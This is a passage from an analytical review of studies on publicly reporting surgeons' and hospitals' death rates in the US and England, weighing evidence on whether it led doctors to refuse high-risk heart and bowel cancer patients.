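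The heart failure result is also hard to explain by missed operations alone. In the national comparison, sicker patients had about as much bypass surgery as before and 1.5 to 1.7 points less angioplasty, yet their heart failure readmissions rose by about two points. Even if every patient who missed angioplasty had come back with heart failure, that would not account for the whole rise. Dranove and colleagues suggest that doctors became more cautious with sick patients generally, in ways Medicare's bills do not record. That may be right, and the delays in treatment fit it, but it means attributing part of the largest harm in the study to changes nobody observed.

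When the researchers looked only at bypass patients, as earlier studies had, they also found that mortality within a year of surgery fell, by about one percentage point. They attribute the fall to healthier patients rather than better care, but their figures are consistent with both. With New York's report cards counted from 1991, mortality fell by 1.0 point among bypass patients who had not been in hospital the previous year and by 1.3 points among those who had. A shift from one group to the other can't explain a fall within each. Surgeons may have chosen healthier patients within each group, based on differences that don't appear in the previous year's bills, or they may have operated better.

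All these estimates assume that, without report cards, heart care in New York and Pennsylvania would have changed in step with other states. They also assume that heart attack patients are a fair stand-in for people who might need bypass surgery, and that report cards did not change who was admitted with a heart attack. Dranove's team checked that heart attack rates had not shifted, allowed for a separate time trend in the two states, and tried the neighbouring states as the comparison. They still found a higher rate of heart failure among sicker patients, but the increase in spending became too uncertain to rely on. Because only two states had these report cards, an unrelated change in either could still distort the results.

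The study's data also end in 1994, when New York's programme was four years old and Pennsylvania's had barely begun. Dranove and colleagues warn that the long-run effect could be good, even large, if weak surgeons left the field and hospitals invested in improving. The departures of low-rated New York surgeons over the following years suggest that at least some of this happened.

### What surgeons said about refusing patients

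Medicare claims do not record why surgeons refuse patients, but researchers can ask the surgeons. For *Influence of Cardiac-Surgery Performance Reports on Referral Practices and Access to Care*, Schneider and Epstein (1996) surveyed a random half of Pennsylvania's cardiologists and heart surgeons in 1995. Among those who answered, 63% of surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients, and 59% of cardiologists reported more difficulty finding surgeons for such patients. The cardiologists' agreement is useful evidence because they had no published surgical death rate of their own to defend.

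Most of these cardiologists also said the guide had little or no influence on whom they recommended. Pennsylvania's report card may therefore have made some surgeons more cautious without doing much to steer patients towards better surgeons. The doctors' complaints also fit the theory, since 79% named inadequate risk adjustment as an important limitation and 53% named unreliable data from hospitals and surgeons.

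*Public reporting of surgical mortality* (Burack and colleagues, 1999) reports a 1997 survey of all 150 heart surgeons in New York, of whom 104 replied anonymously. Of those, 62% had refused to operate on at least one high-risk bypass patient in the previous year, primarily because of public reporting. Refusals were more common among surgeons with less than ten years in practice and those who did fewer than 100 cases a year. A single death raises the published death rate most for surgeons with few cases, so they would be expected to refuse more often if the published figures were driving refusals.

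But 70% of the same surgeons said their practice had not changed. Unless many skipped a question, nearly a third of the surgeons must have both refused a patient and reported no change. Perhaps they had always turned down a few hopeless cases and now had a new reason to give, or they did not consider one patient a year a change.

The figure of 62% includes surgeons who had turned away only one patient, so it doesn't show how many patients were turned away. If each of the 64 or so surgeons had turned away one, the total would be tiny in a state whose hospitals were already doing more than 14,000 bypass operations a year in the early 1990s, but ten each would be a serious problem.

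Surgeons also had a motive to exaggerate, because many of them disliked the reports and could argue against them by telling researchers that publication kept patients from getting operations. On the other hand, doctors would not readily admit, even anonymously, to refusing a patient to protect their own statistics. These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows how large they are. The surveys do establish that many surgeons had the report card in mind when deciding whom to treat, but not how many patients went without surgery or whether those patients would have been better off with it.

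Burack's team tried to address this problem by comparing bypass patients with patients who had aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery, for which New York did not publish results. Surgeons reported that high-risk bypass patients went without an operation more often than dissection patients did. The difference is suggestive, but dissection is an emergency that often kills without surgery, so surgeons would probably have refused fewer of those patients anyway.

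### The dispute over patients leaving New York

Patients whom New York's surgeons refused might go to another state. Omoigui and colleagues (1996) looked for such patients among 9,442 people who had bypass surgery at the Cleveland Clinic in Ohio between 1989 and 1993. The 482 from New York were harder cases than the rest. Of the New Yorkers, 44% had already had open heart surgery, compared with 21.5% of the Ohio patients and 37.4% of those from other states. Their death rate was also higher, at 5.2%, compared with 2.9% for Ohio patients and 3.1% for those from other states. Between 1980 and 1988, before New York's programme, there was no such difference between New Yorkers and other Americans.

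The timing fits, although Omoigui's team concluded only that publication "may have been associated" with more referrals of high-risk patients. At a death rate of 5.2%, about 25 of the New Yorkers operated on in Cleveland died over five years, or five a year. About 440 bypass patients a year died in New York in the early 1990s, so five more would have raised the state's deaths by about 1%. Patients going to Cleveland can therefore explain very little of the 41% fall in New York's adjusted death rate, though other out-of-state hospitals may have taken patients too.

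Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998), in *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling*, counted all of New York's Medicare patients who had bypass surgery outside the state. Their share fell from 12.5% in 1987 to 11.3% in 1992. Older New Yorkers also became more likely to have bypass surgery after a heart attack. Peterson's team found no evidence that the programme had reduced access to surgery or pushed patients out of the state.

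This count plainly shows that there was no exodus, and it is much better evidence on that question than one clinic's records. It is less suited to finding a small flow of very sick patients. People leave the state for surgery for many reasons, including living closer to a hospital across the border, and a drop in routine trips could hide a rise in trips by very sick patients. The increase in surgery after heart attacks could also hide what happened to the sickest patients. Dranove and colleagues found an increase too, in New York and Pennsylvania combined, but when they split the patients by earlier illness, all of the increase was among the healthier ones. Peterson's data also stop in 1992, about a year after the first surgeons' names appeared in print.

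Studies disagree about whether New York's heart patients were getting sicker. Peterson's team report that the state's bypass patients were becoming higher-risk, while Dranove's measure of how sick patients were fell in New York and Pennsylvania between 1990 and 1994. The studies cover different periods and use different measures. Bypass patients may have become sicker up to 1992 and healthier afterwards, but nobody has shown this.

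### Pennsylvania before patients could read the reports

Dranove and colleagues attribute the fall in severity to providers selecting patients, but patients were also choosing providers. Chen and Meinecke (2012), in *Do healthcare report cards cause providers to select patients and raise quality*, tried to separate the two using a gap in Pennsylvania's timetable. In the first three years of the 1990s, hospitals and surgeons there had a reason to select patients, because their results would go into the report cards, but patients could not yet see any report cards. Any effect on deaths in those years had to come from providers.

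Chen and Meinecke found that Pennsylvania's report cards had almost no effect on bypass mortality, reducing it by 0.05 percentage points compared with other states, or one death in every 2,000 operations. Since refusing sick patients and operating better would both lower the death rate, they conclude that Pennsylvania's providers did neither, at least in the short term.

This clever design provides evidence against the idea that surgeons start turning patients away as soon as the state begins collecting data, but weaker evidence about what they do once their names are in the newspaper. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012) notes that providers have less to gain from selecting patients while the results remain unpublished. A surgeon who has not yet seen a colleague suffer for a bad rating may not be very worried about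 getting one. Dranove and colleagues counted Pennsylvania's report cards as taking effect only in 1993, just after the period Chen and Meinecke examined, so both findings could be correct. Patients moving between hospitals within a state would do little to lower the average severity of everyone having surgery there. Patients' choices could explain the fall that Dranove's team found only if sick patients avoided surgery or left the state, or if healthy ones asked for surgery more often.

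### Black and Hispanic patients

Doctors who want to avoid risky patients may judge risk by a patient's race or ethnicity as well as by their illness. If surgeons believed that Black and Hispanic patients were more likely to do badly for reasons the formula left out, publishing surgeons' results would give them a reason to operate on fewer of these patients. Werner, Asch and Polsky tested this in *Racial profiling* (2005) by comparing heart attack patients in New York with those in other states.

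White patients were already more likely than Black or Hispanic patients to have bypass surgery before New York released its first report card. The gap widened immediately after the release, even when adjusted for differences between patients and hospitals, while the comparison states showed no significant change. The researchers found no such effect for angioplasty or diagnostic catheter examinations. Of the three procedures, New York was then publishing results only for bypass surgery, so a broader change in how the state's hospitals treated minority patients is a less likely cause.

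Over time, the gap returned to roughly its earlier size. Surgeons may have learned that these patients did not damage their ratings, or the registry may have begun to record more of the risk that had worried them. The gap may also have widened because white patients got more operations, rather than because Black and Hispanic patients got fewer, since many extra operations went to healthier patients in the same years. Even so, publication seems to have affected who got surgery in ways unrelated to how well surgeons operated.

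### Counting everyone with the illness

*Publicly reporting quality information may inadvertently reduce, rather than improve, care quality* summarises several ways Rachel Werner and David Asch suggested to weaken the incentive to refuse patients. Report cards could include a measure of whether each operation was appropriate, so that a surgeon would gain less by replacing a sick patient who needs surgery with a healthy one who may not. They could focus on what staff do rather than who dies. Or the state could show the results only to the doctors concerned.

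Dranove and colleagues proposed reporting on everyone with a particular illness, including the patients surgeons refused to operate on. New York and Pennsylvania reported only on patients who had a particular operation, and surgeons could decide who those patients were. In the example of the 100 patients, turning away the ten sickest lowered the published death rate from 2.9% to 1%, but under the proposal it would raise the rate to 4.9%.

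California and Wisconsin were already publishing hospital deaths by illness in the early 1990s, using ordinary discharge records. Dranove's team found no robust sign that bypass surgery there had shifted towards healthier patients, and heart failure among heart attack patients fell by 0.6 percentage points relative to other states. Those reports used less detailed data and may have had little influence. The team's method also requires a complete list of people with the illness. Hospitals have one for heart attacks, because nearly everyone who survives long enough is admitted, but not for blocked arteries, because a surgeon can turn down a patient who is still at home before any hospital has a record of them.

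## Angioplasty reporting and the removal of the sickest patients from the count

Researchers can test for patient selection more clearly among heart attack patients than among people awaiting planned surgery. Heart attack patients are already in hospital, and doctors must decide urgently whether to open the blocked artery by angioplasty (PCI). A doctor who withholds PCI from a dying patient keeps that death out of the published figure, but researchers can still see which patients did not have the procedure and what happened to them.

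The risk of death varies widely between patients. Zimmet, in *The Double-edged Sword of Public Mortality Reporting*, puts the death rate at about 0.6% for planned PCI. The rate is close to 5% for STEMI, the type of heart attack in which a clot usually blocks an artery completely, and over 40% for patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts are too weak to supply the body. One patient in shock adds about as much to a doctor's expected deaths as 67 planned procedures. Risk adjustment accounts for this, but if the formula puts the patient's risk at 36% when it is really 40%, the error alone exceeds the combined risk of six planned procedures.

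Most of these deaths also reveal little about the doctor. *Cause and preventability of in-hospital mortality after PCI* cites recent reviews of individual deaths, which found that complications of the procedure rarely caused the death directly and that most patients died because they were already so ill. Emergency patients also can't make much use of published results, because they have virtually no choice of doctor, as *Public reporting of percutaneous coronary interventions* (Wang, Wadhera and Bhatt, 2018) notes. The same paper cites a survey in which only 3% of New York patients had looked at the PCI figures.

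### Fewer procedures in the states that published

Joynt, Blumenthal and colleagues (2012), in *Association of public reporting for percutaneous coronary intervention with utilization and outcomes*, used Medicare records of nearly 98,000 people admitted with heart attacks between 2002 and 2010. They compared New York, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania, which published PCI results, with seven states in the region that did not. In 2010, patients in the reporting states were less likely to have the procedure:

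| Patients, 2010 | PCI in reporting states | PCI in non-reporting states | Adjusted odds of PCI in reporting states |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heart attacks | 37.7% | 42.7% | 18% lower |
| STEMI | 61.8% | 68.0% | 27% lower |
| Cardiogenic shock or cardiac arrest | 41.5% | 46.7% | 21% lower |

The odds are the chance of having PCI divided by the chance of not having it, and the adjustment accounts for differences between patients. Before adjustment, the gap was 5.2 percentage points among the sickest patients, those in shock or cardiac arrest, which was only slightly wider than the 5.0 points among all heart attack patients. If doctors were mainly keeping the riskiest patients out of their figures, the two gaps should have differed more.

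Massachusetts began publishing partway through the study. Before then, 40.6% of its heart attack patients had PCI, compared with 41.8% in the non-reporting states. Afterwards the figures were 41.1% and 45.6%. Among patients in shock or cardiac arrest, the rate in Massachusetts fell slightly, from 44.2% to 43.9%, while the rate in the other states rose from 36.6% to 44.8%. In both groups, the change in Massachusetts differed significantly from the change in the other states.

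This is better evidence than the 2010 figures, because a long-standing difference between the states cannot explain it. However, doctors in Massachusetts carried on much as before rather than cutting back, while doctors elsewhere did more angioplasties. For the sickest patients, the other states only caught up with Massachusetts, which had been well ahead. Publication may have kept Massachusetts from following the regional trend, or its hospitals may have had less room to increase their use of angioplasty.

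### Whether the missing procedures would have helped

In the Harvard School of Public Health's *Heart attack patients in states with public reporting less likely to receive* (2012), Joynt's team suggested that doctors in these states may have performed fewer angioplasties because they feared bad results or because they skipped procedures that were futile or unnecessary. Opening an artery may do nothing for a patient whose brain has gone too long without oxygen. According to Cardiovascular Business' *PCI use drops in states with public reporting*, the cardiologist Mauro Moscucci suggested in an editorial accompanying the study that doctors might be better at recognizing futile cases, which could explain at least part of the lower rate.

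Joynt's team found no overall difference in mortality between heart attack patients in reporting and non-reporting states. That result is consistent with the missing procedures having been useless, but also with some of them having been valuable. Suppose PCI would have saved one in 20 of the patients who missed it. With five fewer procedures per 100 patients, that would mean one extra death per 400 patients, which could easily go undetected in a comparison of this kind.

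The results for STEMI are harder to explain by futility, because PCI is the recommended treatment. Joynt told Cardiovascular Business that STEMI patients had 35% higher odds of death in the reporting states. That is too large an effect to blame on missed procedures alone, so something else about the patients or their care probably differed too. If one in ten of these patients would otherwise die, 35% higher odds mean about three extra deaths per 100 patients, yet only about six fewer patients per 100 had PCI. To account for those deaths, PCI would have had to save half of the patients who missed it.

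Doctors' own accounts suggest that some avoid high-risk patients. Wang and colleagues cite a survey of heart specialists in New York and Massachusetts in which 65% said they had turned down PCI at least twice because a bad outcome would hurt their published results. In the same survey, 59% reported pressure from colleagues to avoid high-risk procedures. Like the surgeons in the earlier surveys, these doctors had a motive to exaggerate.

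*Variation in Likelihood of Undergoing Percutaneous Coronary Intervention for ST-Segment-Elevation Myocardial Infarction* (Nathan, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) covers only STEMI patients in whom doctors had already found the responsible blockage by passing a catheter into the heart's arteries. These patients were less likely to be too frail for any invasive treatment. Nathan told Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that 3.5% of nearly 179,000 such patients at 582 hospitals did not get PCI between 2019 and 2023. At a quarter of the hospitals, the figure was 5%. The untreated patients were more often Black, female, older or in worse health, and the team estimated that PCI might have prevented more than 350 deaths.

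Nathan suspects that doctors were protecting their quality scores. But the study covered hospitals across the country, and the results he described did not separate states that publish from states that do not. Some patients also refuse treatment, for reasons that a registry may not record. The study suggests that avoidable undertreatment still exists, but it does not show how much of it comes from publication.

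### Higher mortality in reporting states

Waldo, McCabe and colleagues (2015), in *Association between public reporting of outcomes with procedural management and mortality*, compared New York and Massachusetts with six non-reporting states in the region, using a national sample of hospital stays from 2005 to 2011 that covered patients of all ages. In the reporting states, the odds of PCI were 19% lower, and 42% lower for patients in shock or cardiac arrest. The odds of dying in hospital were 21% higher there.

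The odds of death were 29% lower in the reporting states among patients who had PCI, but 30% higher among those who did not. Patient selection would produce this pattern. Because the PCI report cards covered only patients who had the procedure, a reader might have concluded from them that New York and Massachusetts had the safest heart attack care in the region.

But Waldo's study has no data from before publication, so it cannot rule out that heart attack patients in these two states already did worse. Counting only deaths in hospital may also exaggerate the difference, because patients who stay longer are more likely to die there than at home. Singh, Mendirichaga and colleagues (2019), in *Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory*, used the same database and nearly the same states to study patients in cardiogenic shock. The median stay was 12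 days in the reporting states and nine in the others. Joynt's study, which found no overall difference, largely avoided this problem by counting deaths within 30 days.

Singh's team also found that heart attack patients in shock in the reporting states had 39% lower odds of getting a pump or similar device to support their circulation. The researchers suggest that publication makes doctors more conservative with very sick patients in general. But doctors in New York and Massachusetts could just as well have been more conservative for reasons unrelated to publication, in which case Waldo's comparison would reflect a regional habit rather than an effect of the report cards.

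### New York stops counting patients in shock

A change in New York's rules helps separate these explanations. In 2006 the state began leaving patients in cardiogenic shock out of its published PCI results on a trial basis, and in 2008 it made the exclusion permanent. If fear of the report card had kept doctors from treating these patients, PCI should have become more common among them once their deaths no longer counted.

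McCabe and colleagues (2016) tested this by comparing New York with California, Michigan, New Jersey and Massachusetts, using statewide hospital records of 45,977 heart attack patients in shock from 2002 to 2012. Zimmet reports that the share of New York's patients who had PCI rose from 30.5% before the change to 39.7% after it, and the share who died in hospital fell from 47.1% to 35.5%. After adjustment, New York's patients were 28% more likely to have PCI than before, compared with 9% in the other states. The risk of death fell by 24% in New York and by 9% elsewhere, according to Healio's *Change in public reporting standards may lead to greater use of PCI*.

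Bangalore, Guo and colleagues (2016), in *Rates of Invasive Management of Cardiogenic Shock in New York*, studied the same policy and put more emphasis on how far New York still lagged. They matched 1,063 New York heart attack patients in shock with 1,063 similar patients from Michigan, which did not publish results.

| Period | Shock patients in New York's published results | PCI in New York | PCI in Michigan | Gap (percentage points) |
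|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–2005 | Included | 31.1% | 41.2% | 10.1 |
| 2006–2007 | Excluded on trial | 39.8% | 52.6% | 12.8 |
| 2008–2011 | Excluded permanently | 40.7% | 57.8% | 17.1 |

Both studies found that the PCI rate in New York rose by nine or ten percentage points but remained lower than in the other states throughout. They used different comparisons. McCabe's team found that the rate changed more in New York than in four other states combined. Bangalore's team compared New York's rate with Michigan's in each period. If one treats their figures as a difference-in-differences, the exclusion seems to have backfired, because PCI rose by 16.6 points in Michigan and only 9.6 in New York.

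That reading relies too heavily on one state. Michigan was also among McCabe's comparison states, so PCI must have risen much less in the other three taken together. Michigan was also unusual because its hospitals shared their PCI results privately in a programme to improve care, which may have made doctors more willing to treat patients in shock. There were also few matched patients. If they were spread evenly over the years, chance alone could shift the seven-point difference by about nine points in either direction. McCabe's study is the better test of how the exclusion affected PCI because it is larger and uses more comparison states.

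Its estimated drop in deaths is too large for the extra PCI alone to explain, though. If New York had changed only as much as the other states, about 33 of every 100 patients in shock would have had PCI and about 43 would have died. The adjusted results imply about 39 procedures and 36 deaths, which is seven fewer deaths with six more procedures. Doctors who had stopped worrying about the report card may have treated these patients more actively in other ways, or New York's care for shock may have improved for unrelated reasons.

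Doctors may also have changed how they recorded shock. Once a diagnosis of shock exempted a case from publication, they had a reason to look for it and write it down. If they then recorded more mild cases, the PCI and survival rates for shock patients would have risen without any change in treatment, because patients with milder shock are more likely to have PCI and to survive. Nobody has shown that this happened on a large scale, but neither study rules it out.

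### No change after the cardiac arrest exclusion

In 2010 New York also excluded from the count selected patients who were in a coma after cardiac arrest, when the heart stops beating. In *Management of Patients With Cardiac Arrest Complicating Myocardial Infarction in New York*, Strom, McCabe and Waldo (2017) followed 26,379 heart attack patients with cardiac arrest in New York and several other states from 2003 to 2013. Before the change, New York's patients were 21% less likely to have PCI than those elsewhere. Afterwards they were 18% less likely, and the difference between the two figures was well within chance. Deaths in New York did not fall faster than in the other states.

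The exclusion may have been too narrow. It covered only some cardiac arrest patients, and a doctor unsure whether a case will count may act as though it will. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Should PCI Outcomes Be Publically Reported?* (2016), the American Heart Association called in 2013 for excluding everyone whose heart had stopped outside hospital. Doctors may instead have held back because they doubted that a comatose patient would wake up, which is the futility explanation again. Publication may also have contributed less to New York's low PCI rates than Joynt's and Waldo's comparisons suggest. Together, the results for shock and cardiac arrest make it likely that publication deterred some doctors, but they don't support blaming it for the whole gap between New York and other states.

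### Proving that a patient is exempt

Bangalore blamed part of the remaining gap on the exclusion rule. In Healio's *Rates of invasive treatment for cardiogenic shock lag in NY* (2016), he said that New York defines shock strictly and that doctors must prove it before the procedure begins. The exclusion applies only to "refractory" shock, which persists despite treatment. Singh and colleagues point out that reviewers may later decide that a patient's shock was not refractory, in which case the death counts on the doctor's record.

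Without such a rule, though, the exclusion would be easy to abuse. Suppose ten borderline patients each have a 20% risk of death, and two die. If staff could classify patients afterwards, they could label the two who died as shock cases and leave the eight survivors in the count. The hospital would then report no deaths among those eight, against 1.6 expected, and would look excellent. Requiring proof in advance prevents this, but it adds paperwork and tests in an emergency.

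Doctors seem to have adapted to the requirement. One way to prove shock is to thread a catheter into the right side of the heart and measure the pressure there. Zimmet notes that this test became less common among heart attack patients in general, but more common among those in shock after New York introduced the exclusion. The measurement can guide treatment, so some of the extra tests may have helped patients. But a doctor who wants a patient excluded has a reason to do the test even when the result would not change the treatment.

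### What exclusion hides

If the count leaves out patients in cardiogenic shock, a hospital could lose far more of them than it should and still have a respectable published death rate. Healio's *PCI mortality rates unaffected by inclusion of patients with cardiogenic shock* (2017) describes a study that recalculated New York's ratings twice, once with all shock patients included and once with all of them excluded. The new ratings correlated almost perfectly with the existing ones for doctors, at 0.99, and strongly for hospitals, at 0.92. But 10% to 15% of the doctors flagged as unusually good or bad under one version of the exclusion were not flagged under the other. The choice of rule hardly changes the ratings statewide, but it is important to the doctors whose names it adds to the list or removes from it.

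These high correlations also suggest that doctors overestimated how much shock patients would hurt their ratings. A simulation by Nathan and others supports this. According to SCAI, a professional society for doctors who perform PCI, it covered 742,293 procedures at 1,634 hospitals and tested what would happen if hospitals dropped the riskiest 10% of their cases. Refusing those patients did not reliably improve a hospital's score and could make it worse (DAIC, 2021). Good hospitals did better than predicted with high-risk patients too, so they would lose some of their best results by turning these patients away. Doctors may still refuse such patients because they fear what a single death would do to their own figures.

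In an editorial quoted by Healio, Frederic Resnic and Arjun Majithia proposed keeping all cases under review but excluding from the public reports every patient in shock and everyone whose heart stopped outside hospital. That would end disputes over whether shock was refractory, and the state could still spot a hospital with terrible results, although the public could not. Altin and Ybarra (2022), in *Nonpublic Internal Reporting of Percutaneous Coronary Intervention Outcomes*, write that SCAI prefers to publish death rates both with and without high-risk patients, and not to publish results for individual doctors. Readers would see the dangerous cases, but hospitals would again have a reason to avoid them.

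Counting everyone with the illness, as Dranove and colleagues proposed, would avoid that problem. *Performance of Hospitals When Assessing Disease-Based Mortality Compared With Procedural Mortality* (Nathan, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) reports death rates at 625 hospitals for all heart attack patients and for PCI patients only. The two rates were only moderately correlated (0.53). Of the hospitals in the best third for all heart attack patients, 43% fell into a lower third for PCI patients. For patients in shock or cardiac arrest, hospitals looked slightly better on the PCI measure than on the measure that included everyone. The researchers saw this as a possible sign that doctors were avoiding the riskiest patients.

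## Named surgeons and hospital league tables in England

Most of the American evidence on refused patients comes from hospitals that compete for business. In England, surgeons mostly work for the National Health Service (NHS), in hospitals run by public bodies called trusts, and their salaries don't depend on attracting patients. If surgeons turn patients away mainly to protect their income, naming them should do less damage in England than in New York.

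### How surgeons' names came out

Hospitals' surgical results began to be published by name in England after an inquiry into deaths in children's heart surgery at Bristol. The inquiry recommended in 2001 that patients should be able to see how hospitals and their surgical units performed. That year Dr Foster, a health data company, published death rates after bypass surgery (CABG) for named hospitals.

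*Factors which influence the cardiac surgeon's decision not to operate on patients* describes the gentler version that the heart surgeons' professional society tried next, a 2003 report that named every surgeon but stated only whether each met the society's standard. Surgeons passed if their results fell within the 99.99% confidence interval around the national average. The interval was so wide that an average surgeon would almost never fail by bad luck, but a fairly poor one could easily pass.

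In 2005 the *Guardian* newspaper published death rates among surgeons' patients, which it had requested from hospitals under the new Freedom of Information Act. That March, heart surgeons in north-west England published their own rates in a paper covering 25 named consultants (Bridgewater, 2005). An official website followed in 2006, and in June 2013 NHS England, the body that runs the health service, extended named results to nine surgical specialties.

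### Heart surgery in north-west England

Bridgewater, Grayson and colleagues (2007), in *Has the publication of cardiac surgery outcome data been associated with changes*, looked for signs that surgeons were refusing high-risk patients. They studied 25,730 patients who had bypass surgery at the region's four NHS heart surgery centres. They scored each patient's risk with EuroSCORE, a European points system based on age, other illnesses and the state of the heart, and compared patients treated from April 1997 to March 2001 with those treated from April 2001 to March 2005.

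The number of high-risk patients rose from an average of 449 a year to 547, which suggests that surgeons were not turning away dangerous cases. The number at very high risk went from 41 to 47, a change that could be due to chance. Over the whole period the death rate fell from 2.4% to 1.8% while the predicted rate rose from 3.0% to 3.5%, so the ratio of actual to predicted deaths fell from 0.8 to 0.51.

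As in New York, some of this increase may come from hospitals recording illness more fully. Fuller recording would also move patients from the low-risk group into the high-risk one, and growth in the high-risk group is the evidence used here against refusal. Each centre checked its own data, without any outside check. Some of the increase must be real, because the median age rose from 63 to 65 and hospitals can't easily exaggerate a patient's age. If predicted risk had stayed at 3.0%, the ratio would still have fallen to 0.6, so recording can explain only about a third of the improvement.

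Two serious risk factors, an earlier bypass operation and a very weak heart, did become less common among surgical patients. Surgeons may have begun to avoid people with these risks, or cardiologists may have been treating more of them by angioplasty (PCI), which improved a lot in those years. The database included only people who had surgery, so it can't show which explanation is right.

A bigger limitation is that the study ends in March 2005, the month in which surgeons' names first appeared with their death rates. It therefore tests the effect of publishing hospitals' results, together with whatever surgeons did because they expected to be next. Bridgewater and colleagues argue that most surgeons expected this after 2001, which is probably true, but expecting publication is different from reading one's own death rate in a newspaper. The region's surgeons had also been receiving confidential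 feedback on their results since 1997, and the researchers say they can't separate its effect from that of publicity.

### Bowel cancer surgery

The best English test avoids most of these problems. In *Effect of public reporting of surgeons’ outcomes on patient selection*, Vallance, Fearnhead and colleagues (2018) followed 111,431 people diagnosed with bowel cancer between April 2011 and March 2015, whether or not they had an operation. Dranove and colleagues had proposed counting American heart patients in a similar way.

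From June 2013, anyone could look up the share of a named surgeon's patients who died within 90 days of planned bowel cancer surgery. Hospital-level results had been public since 2010, so the study measures the added effect of publishing results for named surgeons.

| | Before June 2013 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who had major surgery | 63.3% | 63.2% |
| Predicted deaths after planned surgery | 2.7% | 2.7% |
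| Planned-surgery patients operated on at a different trust from the one that diagnosed them | 5.9% | 5.4% |
| Major operations recorded as urgent or emergency | 15.5% | 15.6% |
| Actual deaths after planned surgery | 2.8% | 2.1% |
| Actual deaths after urgent or emergency surgery | 15.3% | 15.6% |

Surgeons operated on the same share of patients, at the same predicted risk, and did not pass more of them to other hospitals. The fourth row is a test for gaming. Published results left out urgent and emergency operations, so a hospital could have kept a death out of them by relabelling a planned operation as urgent. The share recorded as urgent and the recorded grade of patients' general fitness both hardly changed. The fitness grade is the only item in the risk formula that depends on a doctor's judgement.

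Deaths after planned surgery fell faster than the existing trend. At the old rate, about 733 patients in the second period would have died, but 552 did. Relabelling planned operations as urgent or emergency can't explain much of that 181 gap, because deaths after urgent and emergency operations were only about 15 higher than their old rate would have predicted.

After surgeons' names became public, deaths fell and the usual signs of selection did not appear. The study can rule out a large retreat from surgery, but chance could conceal a fall of about two-thirds of a percentage point in the operation rate, or some 300 patients. The share of planned-surgery patients whose cancer had spread dropped from 9.6% to 7.2%. Vallance and colleagues attribute this to a general change in treatment, because the same was happening in the United States and elsewhere in Europe.

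Whether naming caused the fall in deaths is less certain. The policy covered every English surgeon from the same day, so no region was left without it for comparison. Emergency patients, who had many of the same surgeons and hospitals, provide a partial comparison, and their death rate did not improve. But anything that helped planned surgery in particular would produce the same pattern, and hospitals were increasingly adopting programmes to prepare patients better and speed their recovery. The researchers think naming may have led whole teams to use such methods by making one surgeon feel responsible for the result.

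The data-collection rules probably helped prevent manipulation of the figures. Data on deaths came from the national register, audit staff entered the clinical details, and surgeons could not edit them. The bowel surgeons' association also recommended that the anaesthetist record the patient's fitness grade before the surgeon removed the cancer.

The published figures are still a poor guide to an individual surgeon's performance. Suppose a surgeon does 30 planned operations in a period and each patient has a 4.2% risk of dying, twice the national rate. The surgeon still has a better than one in four chance of recording no deaths. Vallance and colleagues warn of false complacency for this reason.

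Angioplasty results look similar at first sight. Kelham, Wragg and Jones (2019), in *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes*, summarise their group's study of more than 120,000 London patients treated between 2005 and 2015. British cardiologists began publishing results for named doctors in 2012. Deaths within 30 days had been rising as patients became sicker, but were 35% lower after publication. The study found no sign that doctors had begun choosing easier cases, and a larger share of patients were in cardiogenic shock or had survived a cardiac arrest.

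The London results differ strikingly from New York's, but the comparison isn't fair because the London study included only patients who got angioplasty. The number of treated shock patients could have grown even if doctors were turning others away. Kelham and colleagues suggest that NHS doctors may feel less pressure because their patients have less choice of doctor, though this would matter little in emergencies.

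### What surgeons said among themselves

English surgeons mostly believe that publication leads surgeons to turn away high-risk patients. In 2000, before any results were published by name, the BBC programme *Newsnight* surveyed heart surgeons. Bridgewater and colleagues report that 80% favoured publication and 90% thought colleagues were already avoiding high-risk cases in anticipation of it. Vallance and colleagues cite a later survey of 293 bowel surgeons, almost all of whom were concerned that colleagues might avoid risky patients. Yet among bowel cancer patients, the operation rate and the predicted risk did not change after publication.

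Surgeons may overestimate how common the behaviour is, because a few memorable refusals can persuade a whole profession. The behaviour may also be real but limited to a small number of the highest-risk patients, so that it barely affects national averages.

Interviews give some support to the second possibility. For *Professional autonomy and surveillance* (2019), Exworthy, Gabe and colleagues studied heart surgeons at one English hospital from 2008 to 2010. They interviewed five surgeons, shadowed three and sat in on ten private meetings about deaths and complications. The surgeons generally said they would operate on a high-risk patient regardless of the effect on their figures. But one interviewee described private conversations in which a colleague who had lost two patients in three months would say "I'm not going to take on anything risky for the next six months". Exworthy and colleagues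 found no specific case of a surgeon deliberately changing practice because of publication, but they admit that their methods were very unlikely to detect one.

A pause like that isn't necessarily bad for patients if another surgeon takes the hard cases. A surgeon going through a poor run perhaps ought to leave them to somebody else for a while.

The same interviews show the change route working, mostly out of public sight. One surgeon described telling a colleague with bad results to tighten things up over the next three months, and that they would talk again if the results did not improve. Another said the department would deal with a problem before outsiders could see it in the figures. Patients rarely asked about the website, and the people who studied it closely were other heart surgeons. This fits what Kolstad found among Pennsylvania's surgeons.

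Ganeshan and Baburi surveyed trainees in 2019 for *UK Trainee Cardiothoracic Surgeons' Perceptions of Public Outcome Reporting in Surgery* (2021). Of the respondents, 93% thought naming surgeons had made the specialty avoid risk, and 45% thought surgeons exaggerated patients' illnesses in the data. These percentages are uncertain because only 44 of 257 trainees replied, and people with a grievance are more likely to respond. Interviews with ten of them provided more useful detail. One said that a surgeon could test every patient's lungs, knowing that this would occasionally turn up a problem to record. Another said that a surgeon with several pressure readings could choose the highest. An auditor would find nothing wrong in either case because neither practice involves a false entry.

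The trainees also described selection in who operates, which the American studies did not examine. A named consultant is accountable for every death on their list, including those in operations a trainee performs. 77% of respondents said their training had suffered, though one interviewee disagreed, saying they had learned more with a consultant across the operating table. If trainees perform fewer operations, patients may be safer now, but the next generation of surgeons may be less experienced.

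Most respondents opposed publishing individual surgeons' death rates, but 89% supported publishing them by hospital. Leivaditis and colleagues call risk aversion the most consistently documented unintended effect of publication. In England, it is well documented that surgeons believe this effect occurs, but patient data have so far not confirmed it.

### Star ratings and the eight-minute ambulance

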